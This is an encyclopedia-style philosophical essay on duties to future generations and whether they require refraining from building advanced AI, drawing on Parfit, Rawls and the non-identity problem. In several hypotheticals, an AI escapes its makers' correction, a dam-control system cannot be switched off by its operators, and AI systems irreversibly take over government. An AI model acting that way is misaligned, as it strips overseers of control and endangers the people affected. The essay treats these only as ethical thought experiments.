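# Duties to Future Generations and the Creation of Advanced AI

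## The question and the argument in outline

Duties to future generations are moral obligations that people alive now may have toward future people, meaning people who do not exist now but will exist, or would exist under some choice open to us. Philosophers have discussed these duties mostly in connection with savings, natural resources and population size. Some writers now apply them to artificial intelligence as well, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI system might escape human control and end human history or permanently spoil it. If that is a real possibility, people able to build such a system may have a duty today not to do so. Whether they have this duty depends on several separate claims about future people, harm and risk.

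### Origins

The worry is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler claimed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants ever had, and that over the ages they would come to rule the earth. He expected people to live under machines as horses and dogs live under people, without being killed, and thought they would probably be better off. He still called for war to the death against every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

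Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), three chapters of which present a fictional treatise, "The Book of the Machines". Its author fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, not the machines of his own day, and he wants his countrymen to check the process while they still can. They respond by destroying most of their mechanical inventions. Readers have never agreed on how much of this Butler meant, since both texts are satirical, but the reasoning is familiar in that it calls on people to act before a danger exists, for the sake of those who will be alive when it does.

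In the academic literature on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as competent as humans, technical and philosophical writers both came to appeal to the interests of future people. In a 2021 discourse analysis, one researcher coded 81 articles and books on the ethics of such machines, 38 from technical fields, 39 from philosophy and neighbouring disciplines, and four from both. The two groups disagreed about who should govern the technology and whether a machine could discover moral facts, but the researcher found little difference between them on obligations to future generations. Both saw extinction, which would prevent all later lives, as the central danger. This is evidence that such writers widely share the premise, but not that the premise is true. People who choose to write about the ethics of general AI are also more likely than most engineers or philosophers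 to think that it raises grave questions.

### A company's decision

Suppose a company is about to train an AI system more capable than any before it. The system will probably speed up medical research and raise productivity. It might also turn out to be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task, with aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Nobody can say precisely how likely this outcome is. The company must decide whether to train the system and, if it does, whether to release it.

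The feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Definitions differ on whose loss counts, which matters for AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines the loss as humanity's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth. If machines replaced humans and flourished, humanity would have lost everything, but intelligent life from Earth would continue.

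In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He holds that people could build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, because evolution is unlikely to have brought human brains anywhere near the ceiling of intelligence, and thinking does not require biological tissue. They may do so before long, though he regards this claim about timing as much more open to dispute. He adds that unless the developers align the machine, giving it goals that fit human values, it may form very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

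By late 2026, people inside the leading laboratories were describing their situation in similar terms. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on 24 November that employees of the two companies, which make the Claude and GPT models, feared that some internal models were too dangerous to release. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" and that developers needed to slow down enough to get through the next stretch safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes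 the company's explanation that it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy.

These reports are evidence that well-placed people are worried, but they do not measure the probability of a catastrophe. The only estimates of that probability are opinions. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many people put the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction at around 10%.

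### The argument in five steps

Someone who thinks the company should hold back for the sake of future people can reason as follows. Each step comes with the most direct way of denying it.

1. The interests of future people count. *One could deny that people who do not exist can have claims on anybody.*
2. A dangerous AI system could harm or wrong future people. *One could deny that the danger is real, or that a choice can harm people who would not have existed without it.*
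3. Imposing such a risk is wrong unless something justifies it. *One could deny that a risk wrongs anyone if the harm never comes.*
4. The usual justifications fail. *One could deny this by pointing to the lives that the technology might save, or to rivals who would build it anyway.*
5. So there is a present duty to refrain. *One could deny that the duty falls on this company, or that it is a duty to stop rather than a duty to take care.*

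The first step seems modest to anyone who agrees with Derek Parfit that leaving broken glass in a wood is no more excusable when the child who will step on it has not yet been born. People disagree more about what form concern for future people should take. On a person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs a particular person, and an outcome is bad only if it is bad for a particular person. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person, because a world that contains less of what has value is worse, whoever lives in it.

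Writers define the person-affecting view differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* includes everyone who does or will exist, so a child born in 2150 counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same name for a perspective that includes only people alive now. If a system made life wretched for the people of 2150 but harmed no one alive today, one could object to it on the encyclopedia's version but not on Bostrom's.

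Person-affecting views make the second step hard. If a catastrophe left people alive in misery, its victims might owe their existence to the decision to build the system, because that decision would also have influenced which people were born. This is the non-identity problem. Extinction raises a different problem, because it leaves no later people to be its victims. An impersonal view avoids both problems but gives up the idea that the builders have wronged somebody.

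The second step also contains a factual claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for the danger to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises is false. For instance, scientific obstacles might keep AI systems weak, or humanity might ban the research. A critic of the duty can appeal to the scientific obstacles but hardly to the ban, since humanity would then survive by doing roughly what the duty demands.

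Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, assess three common objections, including the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", according to which people would have chances to intervene before a failing system caused the most serious harm. If that is right, catastrophe is less likely. The second step, however, is only that a system *could* do harm. Unless the critic can show that the probability is negligible, the question becomes whether the company may take the risk.

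Ordinary morality distinguishes a duty not to harm, which forbids making others worse off, from a duty of beneficence, which requires making things go better for them. Most people think the duty not to harm is stricter. They would say that someone who gives nothing to a hospital may be mean, but that someone who poisons its water does far worse, even if equally many patients die. The distinction weighs against the company, because if it builds the system and the system kills people, it has caused those deaths, whereas if it holds back and people die of diseases the system would have cured, it has at most failed to help.

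Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody knows the probability in the AI case, and a new model might do good worth much more than five minutes, though far more lives are also at risk. The taxi driver at least asks the passengers. A company could in principle ask living people, for example through elections, but nobody can ask future people.

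Those who give no special weight to the duty not to harm will prefer to reason from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Take a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

which, as Häggström remarks, is a lot of corpses for a single product. Now replace the living with the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might yet live on Earth, an estimate of Bostrom's that rests on conservative assumptions, and the same one-in-a-million chance gives an expected loss of ten billion lives. Calculations of this kind are a main support of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a main moral priority of our time. They are also a reason why many people distrust it, since a large enough future can make even a minute probability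 seem decisive.

The five steps do not depend on longtermism. They require that the interests of future people count for something, which is compatible with caring more about the living. Häggström goes further and calls longtermism "an impractical detour" because he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everybody by 2030.

That shortcut works only if the living would be better off without the gamble, and Bostrom denies that they would. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that turned out well might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people alive now could reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe for a chance at much longer lives. Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of this calculation. He defers the impersonal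 analysis, but mentions his 2003 result that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

If he is right about both, the interests of the living may favour going ahead fairly soon while the interests of future people favour waiting, and the answer then depends on the first step of the argument. The duty not to harm also reveals a weakness in his analogy. A heart patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence also accepts that risk on behalf of everyone else. Causing a death by launching is not obviously morally equivalent to failing to prevent one.

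Amodei offers a different justification. He argues that the risk from AI isn't fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern those developers. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. The company in the example would then have no duty to refrain, though it would have a demanding duty of care.

### Never, not yet, or only under conditions

Even if all five steps hold, "refrain" can mean several things. In the broadest sense, it means that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. Butler took that position about machines in general, but it is rarer today than the headlines suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they propose a treaty with no end date. But as Bostrom points out, they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very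 long delay.

The five steps would not support a permanent prohibition, because they depend on the risk being unjustified. If research made the risk small enough, taking it might be justified, and future people would be among those who stood to gain. An argument for a permanent prohibition would also have to claim either that no research could ever make the risk acceptable or that humans should not create their own successors, even kind ones, which was Butler's complaint.

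A more common conclusion is that nobody should build a superintelligence yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes an October 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement.

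The third conclusion, held by Amodei, is that companies may build advanced AI, but only under conditions. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable and believes safe development is possible, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

"Not yet" and "only under conditions" are similar positions, since both permit building once it is safe. Their supporters disagree largely about facts. Lifland expects that many years of slowdown will be necessary before anyone can align a superintelligence with high confidence, while Amodei thinks that careful developers can keep the risk small as they go. The positions also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A company whose rule is to stop once it believes safe development is impossible will keep building while the evidence is unclear. Häggström would require developers to show before deployment that the risk is small,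 so they would have to wait if the evidence were unclear.

The answer may also differ between training and release. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic's delay in November came earlier, before pretraining had begun. If a system could escape or do damage while still in the laboratory, a duty that applied only to release would not prevent that harm.

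## Whether people not yet born can be owed anything

The case against building a dangerous AI system starts from the claim that the interests of future people count. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can owe anything to a person who does not yet exist, and many economists give a harm less weight the later it occurs. If either group is right, a company could ignore most of the people a catastrophe would affect.

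### The broken glass

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later the glass wounds a child. If Parfit had buried the glass safely, the child would have walked through unharmed. His act therefore harms the child, and he asks whether it matters morally that the child did not exist when he acted.

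He thinks it makes none, and supports this by comparing time with space. Suppose he shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds somebody. If he should have known that someone might be there, he is guilty of gross negligence. He cannot excuse himself by saying that the victim was far away or that he could not tell who it would be. Remoteness in time, he writes, "has, in itself, no more significance than remoteness in space", so the same excuses fail for the glass. Grey (1996), in *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity*, calls this idea the Principle of Chronological Impartiality.

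The example assumes that the same child exists whether or not Parfit buries the glass. He calls such a decision a Same People Choice, meaning that exactly the same people will ever live whichever option he takes. This makes it possible to compare the child's life with the wound to the same child's life without it.

Even burying the glass might affect who is born. Someone who stops to dig a hole gets home later, and over a century such small changes could spread until different children are playing in the wood. Grey thinks even trivial changes to history would have had a cascade of such consequences. Parfit allows for this by saying that when nobody can predict the particular effects on who is born, we can morally ignore them and treat the decision as a Same People Choice. The broken glass is therefore an idealised case, useful because only the date of the injury changes.

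### A flaw in a water system

Suppose that in 2026 a company releases an AI system to run a region's water supply. Its engineers know that if a certain sensor fails during a severe drought, the system will add far too much chlorine. They could correct this in an afternoon but don't bother. In 2060 the sensor fails during a severe drought, and the water injures a woman born in 2035.

Much of Parfit's case applies here too. The engineers leave behind a hazard that they could easily have removed, they can foresee that it may hurt somebody, and the victim had no part in creating it. If the woman had been born in 2016, nobody would doubt that they had treated her badly, and it is hard to see why her being born later would excuse them.

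The cases also differ in that operators will inspect and update the water system for 34 years and may find the flaw, whereas the glass lies where Parfit left it. If the engineers' warning is ignored, much of the blame shifts to the operators. The system also supplies clean water, perhaps to the woman herself throughout her childhood, while nobody gains from broken glass. Finally, Parfit stipulates that the glass will wound a child, but real engineers know only that an accident is possible. Such an accident may injure everyone who drinks the water.

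The most important difference is that some decisions about the system could change who is born. Correcting the flaw before release would alter almost nothing in anyone's life until the accident, so for practical purposes the same people would be born either way. But cancelling the release or postponing it for a year could change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. So the parallel with the glass is close when the engineers are deciding whether to correct the flaw, but much looser when the company is deciding whether to release the system.

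### Rights that nobody holds yet

What we owe people often depends on what they have a right to. The philosopher Richard De George objected that future people cannot have rights because they do not exist. He wrote, "They cannot now, therefore, be the present bearer or subject of anything" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person who does not exist has no height or debts, and it seems just as odd to say that they have rights. If we can owe a duty only to someone who has a corresponding right, then on this argument nobody now owes future people anything.

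The usual reply, which the encyclopedia endorses, is that future people have no rights now, but that this doesn't matter. The woman will exist in 2060, and her interests then will give her a right not to be poisoned. The engineers' decision in 2026 can damage those interests and so violate that right. De George's conclusion would follow only if nothing but existing rights could limit what people may do now.

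Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, makes the disagreement more exact with the help of two conditions taken from the philosopher Axel Gosseries:

- An obligation exists only if the matching right already exists.
- A person has rights only once that person exists.

Anyone who accepts both conditions must conclude that the engineers have no duty in 2026 based on the woman's rights. The usual reply is to reject the condition on obligations, so that a duty in 2026 can be based on a right that begins later. Robert Elliot, who set out this reply in 1989, also described the alternative of rejecting the condition on persons. On that view, the woman already has her right in 2026, although she does not yet exist.

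Unruh (2016), in *Present Rights for Future Generations*, prefers a view of the latter kind, holding that the rights people will have later cannot fully explain our obligations now. Unruh argues that our own future selves should count as having rights, though they do not exist yet, and that people often have obligations while unsure whether anybody is there. A demolition crew, for example, must search a building before blowing it up, even if it turns out to be empty. Unruh concludes that a right-holder can be a placeholder, meaning a set of individuals with certain properties whose existence or identity may be unknown. In the water example, this would be whoever is drinking from the supply when the sensor fails. Griffith uses eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real, to defend the rights of future people. On this view, the woman exists, but at a later time.

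The usual reply seems sufficient here and requires no theory of time. Unruh is right that it leaves unexplained how a right can bind anyone before it exists, but people accept in ordinary life that it can. A builder putting up a nursery school must not line it with asbestos, even if the first pupils have yet to be conceived, and the duty applies during construction, when the builder can still prevent the harm. For AI, it matters that the reply works only if there will be future people to hold the rights, so extinction needs a separate argument.

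Griffith also considers the objection that future people cannot have a right to a resource that no longer exists in their time, since a right that nobody could satisfy seems to be no right at all. This may be a problem for the claim that people in 2400 have a right to today's oil. It does not affect a right not to be injured, which the engineers can satisfy by correcting the flaw.

A version of the objection that is harder to answer comes from the will theory of rights, on which having a right means having the power to demand or waive another person's duty. People who live long after us can never have this power over us, so on this theory they will have no rights against us even once they exist. When future people's rights are written into law, someone alive has to invoke them, and a will theorist can say that the power belongs to that representative. The rival interest theory holds that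 people have a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to place others under a duty. On that theory future people can have rights against us, as Truccone-Borgogno explains. The interest theory also fits infants better, since they can't demand or waive anything but still seem to have a right not to be injured.

A will theorist can still hold that the engineers must not leave the flaw. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, distinguishes an obligation owed to future people from an obligation regarding them. Someone who promises a dying friend to look after a garden has an obligation regarding the garden but owes it to the friend. Similarly, the engineers might owe it to their fellow citizens not to leave hazards for later people. This account would not imply that the woman herself has a grievance.

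The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought that later people would have a right to accuse us. In a passage that Harper's printed in *Jonas on the Duty to Subsequent Generations* (2007), he argued that they will have this right because they never asked to exist, if we have spoiled the world for them through careless and avoidable acts. They can blame only their parents for their existence, but they can blame much more distant predecessors for the conditions they live in. Jonas holds that they will have this right when they are alive to use it, which is also the usual reply to De George.

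### Giving nothing in return

Another objection is that justice depends on reciprocity. People alive now can improve or ruin the lives of people in 2400, who can neither help nor harm us. Parfit mentions the view that moral principles cover only people who can harm and benefit each other, but he assumes that we should reject it. The view deserves a fuller answer, because many obligations arise from cooperation, such as the duty to return a favour or to pay for work.

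John Rawls, the American political philosopher, met this difficulty when he extended his theory of justice to later generations. He asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where they do not know their own place in society. Their ignorance usually keeps them fair, because someone who might be poor has no reason to choose rules that favour the rich. But it fails to do so when they decide how much to save for their successors. As Brandstedt explains, they do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and the people choosing cannot change that. Either way, they do best by consuming everything they have, so they agree to save nothing.

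Rawls first avoided this result by supposing that the people choosing care about their descendants, as heads of families do. Partridge, in *Rawls and Posterity*, objects that this breaks Rawls's own rule that principles of justice must be general. He also discusses R. M. Hare's simpler remedy, which is to have people choose one rule for all generations without knowing which is theirs. They would not let each generation use up the world's resources, because their predecessors could then leave them nothing. Rawls later adopted a similar remedy, requiring people to choose a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed.

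The resulting principle of just savings is fairly modest. According to the encyclopedia, each generation must save only enough to establish just institutions. Once these are secure, justice no longer requires saving, but people must still do what is necessary for their successors to keep living under them. Mogensen writes in *The good news about just saving* that philosophers widely regard Rawls's attempts at a theory of justice between generations as failures.

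The reciprocity objection is much weaker against a duty not to injure people than against a duty to save for them. Rawls was asking how much wealth a generation must pass on, and it is natural to ask who contributed to wealth when dividing it. A ban on injuring people does not seem to depend on their contribution. Hikers must not roll boulders onto a village of strangers, and the villagers' inability to retaliate hardly makes it more acceptable. One could consistently hold that all morality consists of bargains for mutual advantage, but this view removes protection from the helpless among the living as well as from the unborn. The savings principle would in any case count against releasing an AI system likely to destroy just institutions, since it requires each generation to preserve them.

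The objection also assumes that the generations never meet, but in the water example their lives overlap. The woman born in 2035 may live alongside the engineers for several decades, pay taxes that support them in old age and sue them over the accident. Brandstedt notes that different age groups can have reciprocal relations for as long as they coexist. Many people who fear advanced AI expect the danger within years or decades, so some of the future people at risk would be the children and grandchildren of those working on these systems now.

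Grey describes two views that limit our obligations by affection or shared values instead of exchange. John Passmore based concern for the future on love, which could extend from our grandchildren to their grandchildren and so on. Martin Golding restricted obligations to people who share our social ideal, so the more distant a generation is, the less likely we are to owe it anything. Grey objects that, on Passmore's view, we would owe nothing to people in an unlovable future, even if we had brought it about. The same objection works against Golding. If a company's AI system changed a society until its members no longer shared any of our ideals, the company would be released from its obligations to them by the harm it had caused.

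### Not knowing what they will want

Sackris points out in *Genetic Modification and Future Generations* that it seems impossible to know what future generations will want. Someone trying to benefit them may preserve things they don't care about and neglect what they would have valued.

This is a fair objection to detailed plans on their behalf, but avoiding serious harm requires much less knowledge. The encyclopedia appeals to basic needs, which do not depend on taste. Without food, people become apathetic, suffer organ damage and may die, whatever their nationality, religion or century. We also do not have to know who they are, because the relevant obligations rest on features all human beings share. The engineers can be sure the woman will not want to drink poison, even though they have no idea what music she will like. They may be unsure whether the accident will ever happen, but that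 uncertainty concerns the risk and does not put her interests in doubt.

The case is harder if our choices also shape what future people want, a possibility Sackris raises. AI might increase our power to do this. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention that a general AI system might become so powerful that the goals its makers first gave it would remain fixed for a very long time. Such a system might meet everyone's basic needs and bring people up to be content with the lives it arranged for them. Samuel Butler's humans, whom machines keep as people keep horses and dogs, would be in roughly this position, well fed and perhaps without complaint. Whether anyone had wronged them would depend on whether people have an interest in governing themselves even if they do not miss it, which a list of basic needs does not settle.

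### Discounting

Economists who compare costs and benefits at different dates usually discount the later ones, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. This makes sense for money because savings earn interest. If the interest rate is 5% a year, a company that must pay £105 next year needs to set aside only £100 today. Some people discount harms, including deaths, in the same way.

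At 5% a year, a death *t* years from now has 1/1.05<sup>*t*</sup> of the weight of a death today. After 100 years the divisor is about 131, so the wound to Parfit's child would count for less than a hundredth of the same wound today. After 425 years it is

1.05<sup>425</sup> ≈ 1,013,000,000.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death now counts as much as about a billion deaths 425 years from now. Parfit's example is that one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years, though the figure is closer to 40 billion. A lower rate only postpones the result. At 1%, one death now equals about 69 deaths after 425 years, and the number reaches a billion after roughly 2,080 years. An official in 1601 who discounted lives at 5% would have had to save one person alive then rather than a billion people in 2026.

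Parfit calls such discounting indefensible. He accepts that distance in time correlates with some things that matter, such as how well we can predict the effects of our actions, but he thinks the correlation is too rough to justify a fixed discount rate. Engineers who bury nuclear waste may not know whether the containers will leak in a thousand years. They should account for this doubt when they estimate the chance of a leak, and not treat the people it would kill as less important.

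Pure time discounting gives less weight to well-being merely because it comes later, and Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject it. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen suggests that this agreement may come from neglecting agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own relationships and position. Parents may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, and a generation might likewise favour itself and its immediate successors. Mogensen discusses Parfit's objection that this gives no reason to discount grave harms, since parents who may buy a bicycle for only their own child still may not poison a neighbour's child.

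A different reason for giving less weight to distant people is that they may never exist. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that the yearly risk of extinction is high enough for us to consider mainly the next few thousand years. The arithmetic is similar. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year, the chance of humanity surviving for 425 years would be

0.999<sup>425</sup> ≈ 0.65.

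If humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving another 425 years, a flaw certain to kill a billion people at that point, provided humanity is still there, would cause about 650 million expected deaths. The discount reflects the chance that these people will never exist, and each death still counts in full if they do. A discount rate based on extinction risk must also fit the evidence about that risk. Justifying an annual rate of 5% this way would require believing that humanity has about one chance in a billion of lasting another 425 years.

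AI developers have a special reason to be careful with this second kind of discount. A company might argue that distant people count for little because humanity will probably not last, even though its own system could be what ends it. If building the system lowers the chance that later people exist, that reduction is part of the harm the decision may do. A company that treated it as a discount would give later people less weight the more its system endangered them.

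### How strong the duty is, and who it covers

None of the objections shows that a person's date of birth cancels a duty not to injure that person. The engineers owe the woman born in 2035 the same care as a stranger already alive, if the risk to both is the same. How much care they owe is a separate question. They could have corrected the flaw in an afternoon. If fixing it had taken ten years and left the region without safe water in the meantime, they might have been justified in going ahead without the fix, and for the same reasons whether the possible victims were born or unborn. People who agree that date of birth is irrelevant can still disagree about how far the duty not to harm outweighs the good a system would do.

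It is also unclear whether the duty covers people who would not exist without the decision that endangers them. Two well-known cases about nuclear waste, the Nuclear Technician and the Risky Policy, differ on whether the victims would have existed anyway. The engineers' failure to correct the flaw is like the broken glass, because the woman would still have been born if they had corrected it, and she would have been healthier. But suppose that her parents met only because the new water system brought them to the region for work. Then she would not have had a safer life if the company had never released the system, because she would never have been born.

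## Whether people can be harmed by a choice that also caused them to exist

If the woman's parents met only because of the water system, the company can say that it has not made her worse off. Anyone who makes a large enough decision about technology could offer the same defence. This is called the non-identity problem because the people who suffer under one policy are not identical to those who would have lived under another.

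### How a policy changes who is born

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* set out the problem in 1983, starting from the timing of conception. On one view of personal identity, you could only have come from the egg and sperm that produced you. If your parents had conceived a few months later, a different egg and sperm would have met, and the child would have been somebody else. On a rival view, you could have come from different cells or even had different parents. For example, if another ancient Greek couple had had a son who wrote the *Republic*, he would have been Plato. But nobody thinks this would actually have happened, so the two views agree in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would very probably mean a different sperm cell and therefore a different person.

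Large policies affect when people conceive and with whom. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television went off the air an hour early, and Parfit says this changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus student exchange programme.

These changes accumulate, because someone who would not have existed could not have had children. Suppose that a policy changes the identity of only 10% of the children in the first generation after it, and that they grow up and pair off at random with everyone else. A child of the second generation would have existed without the policy only if both parents would have, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Squaring again for each new generation gives

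0.9, 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03, 0.001.

By the seventh generation, born nearly two centuries later, at most about one person in a thousand would also have existed without the policy. The true share would be lower, since the policy keeps affecting when people meet and conceive. Parfit likewise thinks that after two centuries nobody alive would have been born either way, and he asks how many of us would exist if railways had never been invented.

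Now suppose the policy causes suffering two centuries later, but the people who suffer have lives worth living. They would not have been better off under the alternative, because they would never have existed. Philosophers disagree about whether bringing someone into a good life benefits that person, but Parfit points out that the policy was not worse for these people either way. So anyone who believes that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody must accept that the policy was not wrong.

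### The technician and the policy

Parfit contrasts two cases. In the Nuclear Technician, a man is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. If he had checked the tank, the same people would have been born and would have escaped the catastrophe.

In the Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies that are both completely safe for at least two centuries. One gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but carries risks later. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a similar catastrophe kills and injures thousands. None of these victims would have existed under the other policy. The community's choice is worse for nobody who ever lives, unlike the technician's choice, which is worse for the people it kills.

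An AI engineer could be in the technician's position. Suppose her job is to test the procedure for switching off an AI system that controls dams. The test would run overnight without delaying the release, but she skips it, and later engineers copy the faulty procedure into each successor system. A century later, one of these systems opens the dams, the operators cannot switch it off, and thousands of people drown. If she had run the test, almost all of them would still have been born, and they would have survived.

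A society that decides to develop AI as fast as possible is more like the community in the Risky Policy. Its choice affects which jobs exist, which cities grow and whom people meet. If this changed the identity of half the children in the first generation, fewer than one in 250 people in the fourth generation, born about a century later, would have existed under a slower policy.

A single company could make some choices that affect who is born and others that don't. If a failed test would have led the company to postpone its release by a year, even the engineer's negligence might have affected who was born. It seems odd that she should have a better excuse because the delay would have been longer. This is some reason to suspect that a principle is mistaken if it makes everything depend on who would have existed.

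### Who can complain about a loss of control?

Suppose a society can develop AI slowly or fast. If it goes slowly, developers learn to control each generation of systems before they build the next. If it goes fast, medicine and living standards improve sooner, but over several decades AI systems take over government and the economy in a way that humans cannot reverse. The takeover is so gradual that everyone alive when the choice is made still gains overall.

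The society goes fast, and a century later a woman called Mira is born. She is healthy, has friends and enjoys most of her life. But AI systems decide where she lives and what work she does, nobody can overrule them, and this makes her miserable for long periods. For simplicity, suppose her life contains 60 years of happiness and five years of suffering. If the society had gone slowly, Mira would never have existed, and a man called Tomas would have lived instead, with 70 years of happiness and one year of suffering.

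Mira cannot truly say that slow development would have been better for her, because she would not have existed under it. Tomas never exists, so he cannot complain either, and the people who made the choice gained from it. The claim that "the people of the next century" are worse off can be true without any individual being worse off, because the phrase refers to Mira and her contemporaries under one policy and to Tomas and his under the other.

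Another reply is that when the society made its choice, Mira's birth was extremely unlikely under either policy, so fast development may not have given her a better chance of existing. Some philosophers conclude that such a choice can make things worse for the person after all. Fast development might therefore have been a bad prospect for her beforehand, but she would still almost certainly not have existed without it.

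If the society's choice makes nobody worse off, there may be no objection to it, a weaker objection than there would otherwise have been, or one that is just as strong. Parfit favours the last conclusion, which he calls the No Difference View, and supports it with an example about two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that harms the child they are carrying and treat those who have it. The other would test women who plan to conceive and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it disappears. Each would prevent the same disability in 1,000 children a year, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would be worse for no one, because couples would have had different children if they had waited. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He admits that some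 people disagree and that no familiar principle settles the matter.

The American philosopher David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong, although he agrees that they can make things go much worse. He thinks this is less implausible once we notice how often people are morally permitted not to make things better. For instance, most people believe that it would be good to send money to save a distant child's life, but not wrong to keep it. Boonin concedes that his conclusion is harder to accept in the case of the Risky Policy, because that policy means killing tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living.

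Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative is worse for nobody, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. This answers Boonin's general claim well, since one such case is enough to refute it. But it does not settle the choice about AI, because slow development would be worse for people who die of diseases that faster research would have cured. One must still ask how much weight Mira's suffering has against their loss.

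### Harm as falling below a threshold

Perhaps Mira has a complaint that does not depend on comparing her life with another she might have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a threshold account of harm, on which an action can harm people by causing them to exist in a condition below some standard. If the agent cannot avoid causing such harm altogether, the action counts as harming them only if the agent fails to minimize it. On this account, we compare a person's condition with how well off she *ought* to be, so it does not matter that she would otherwise not have existed.

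What this implies for Mira depends on the standard:

- If the standard is the satisfaction of basic needs, fast development has not harmed her, since she has food, shelter and medicine.
- If it is the average well-being of her contemporaries, she has no complaint so long as the AI systems treat everybody equally badly.
- If it is the average well-being of the people who made the choice, she may be above it, because she is richer and healthier than they were.
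- If it is life under just institutions, which is the threshold in Rawls's account of what generations owe each other, she falls below it, because she and everyone else have lost any say in how they are governed.

So when a loss of control leaves people comfortable, the threshold account supports a complaint about it only if they are entitled to more than comfort. That is plausible, but it needs a separate argument.

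The account also seems to overlook some harms. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible harms him, even though he remains far above any reasonable threshold. The encyclopedia's remedy is to count an action as harmful if it either puts someone below the threshold or makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. But harms that meet both conditions may be more serious than harms that meet only one. The objection to the society might therefore be weaker than the objection to the engineer who skips the test, since she would have wronged her victims in two ways and the society would have wronged Mira in only one.

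A further difficulty is that Mira is glad to be alive. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people who do not regret the act that caused them to exist may be willing to waive any right it violated, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would consent to urgent surgery. Defenders of the threshold account reply that she can have a legitimate complaint about how she came to exist without wishing that it had never happened. This reply seems right, though limited. A child whose father conceived him to sell him into slavery may be glad to exist and still have a grievance against his father.

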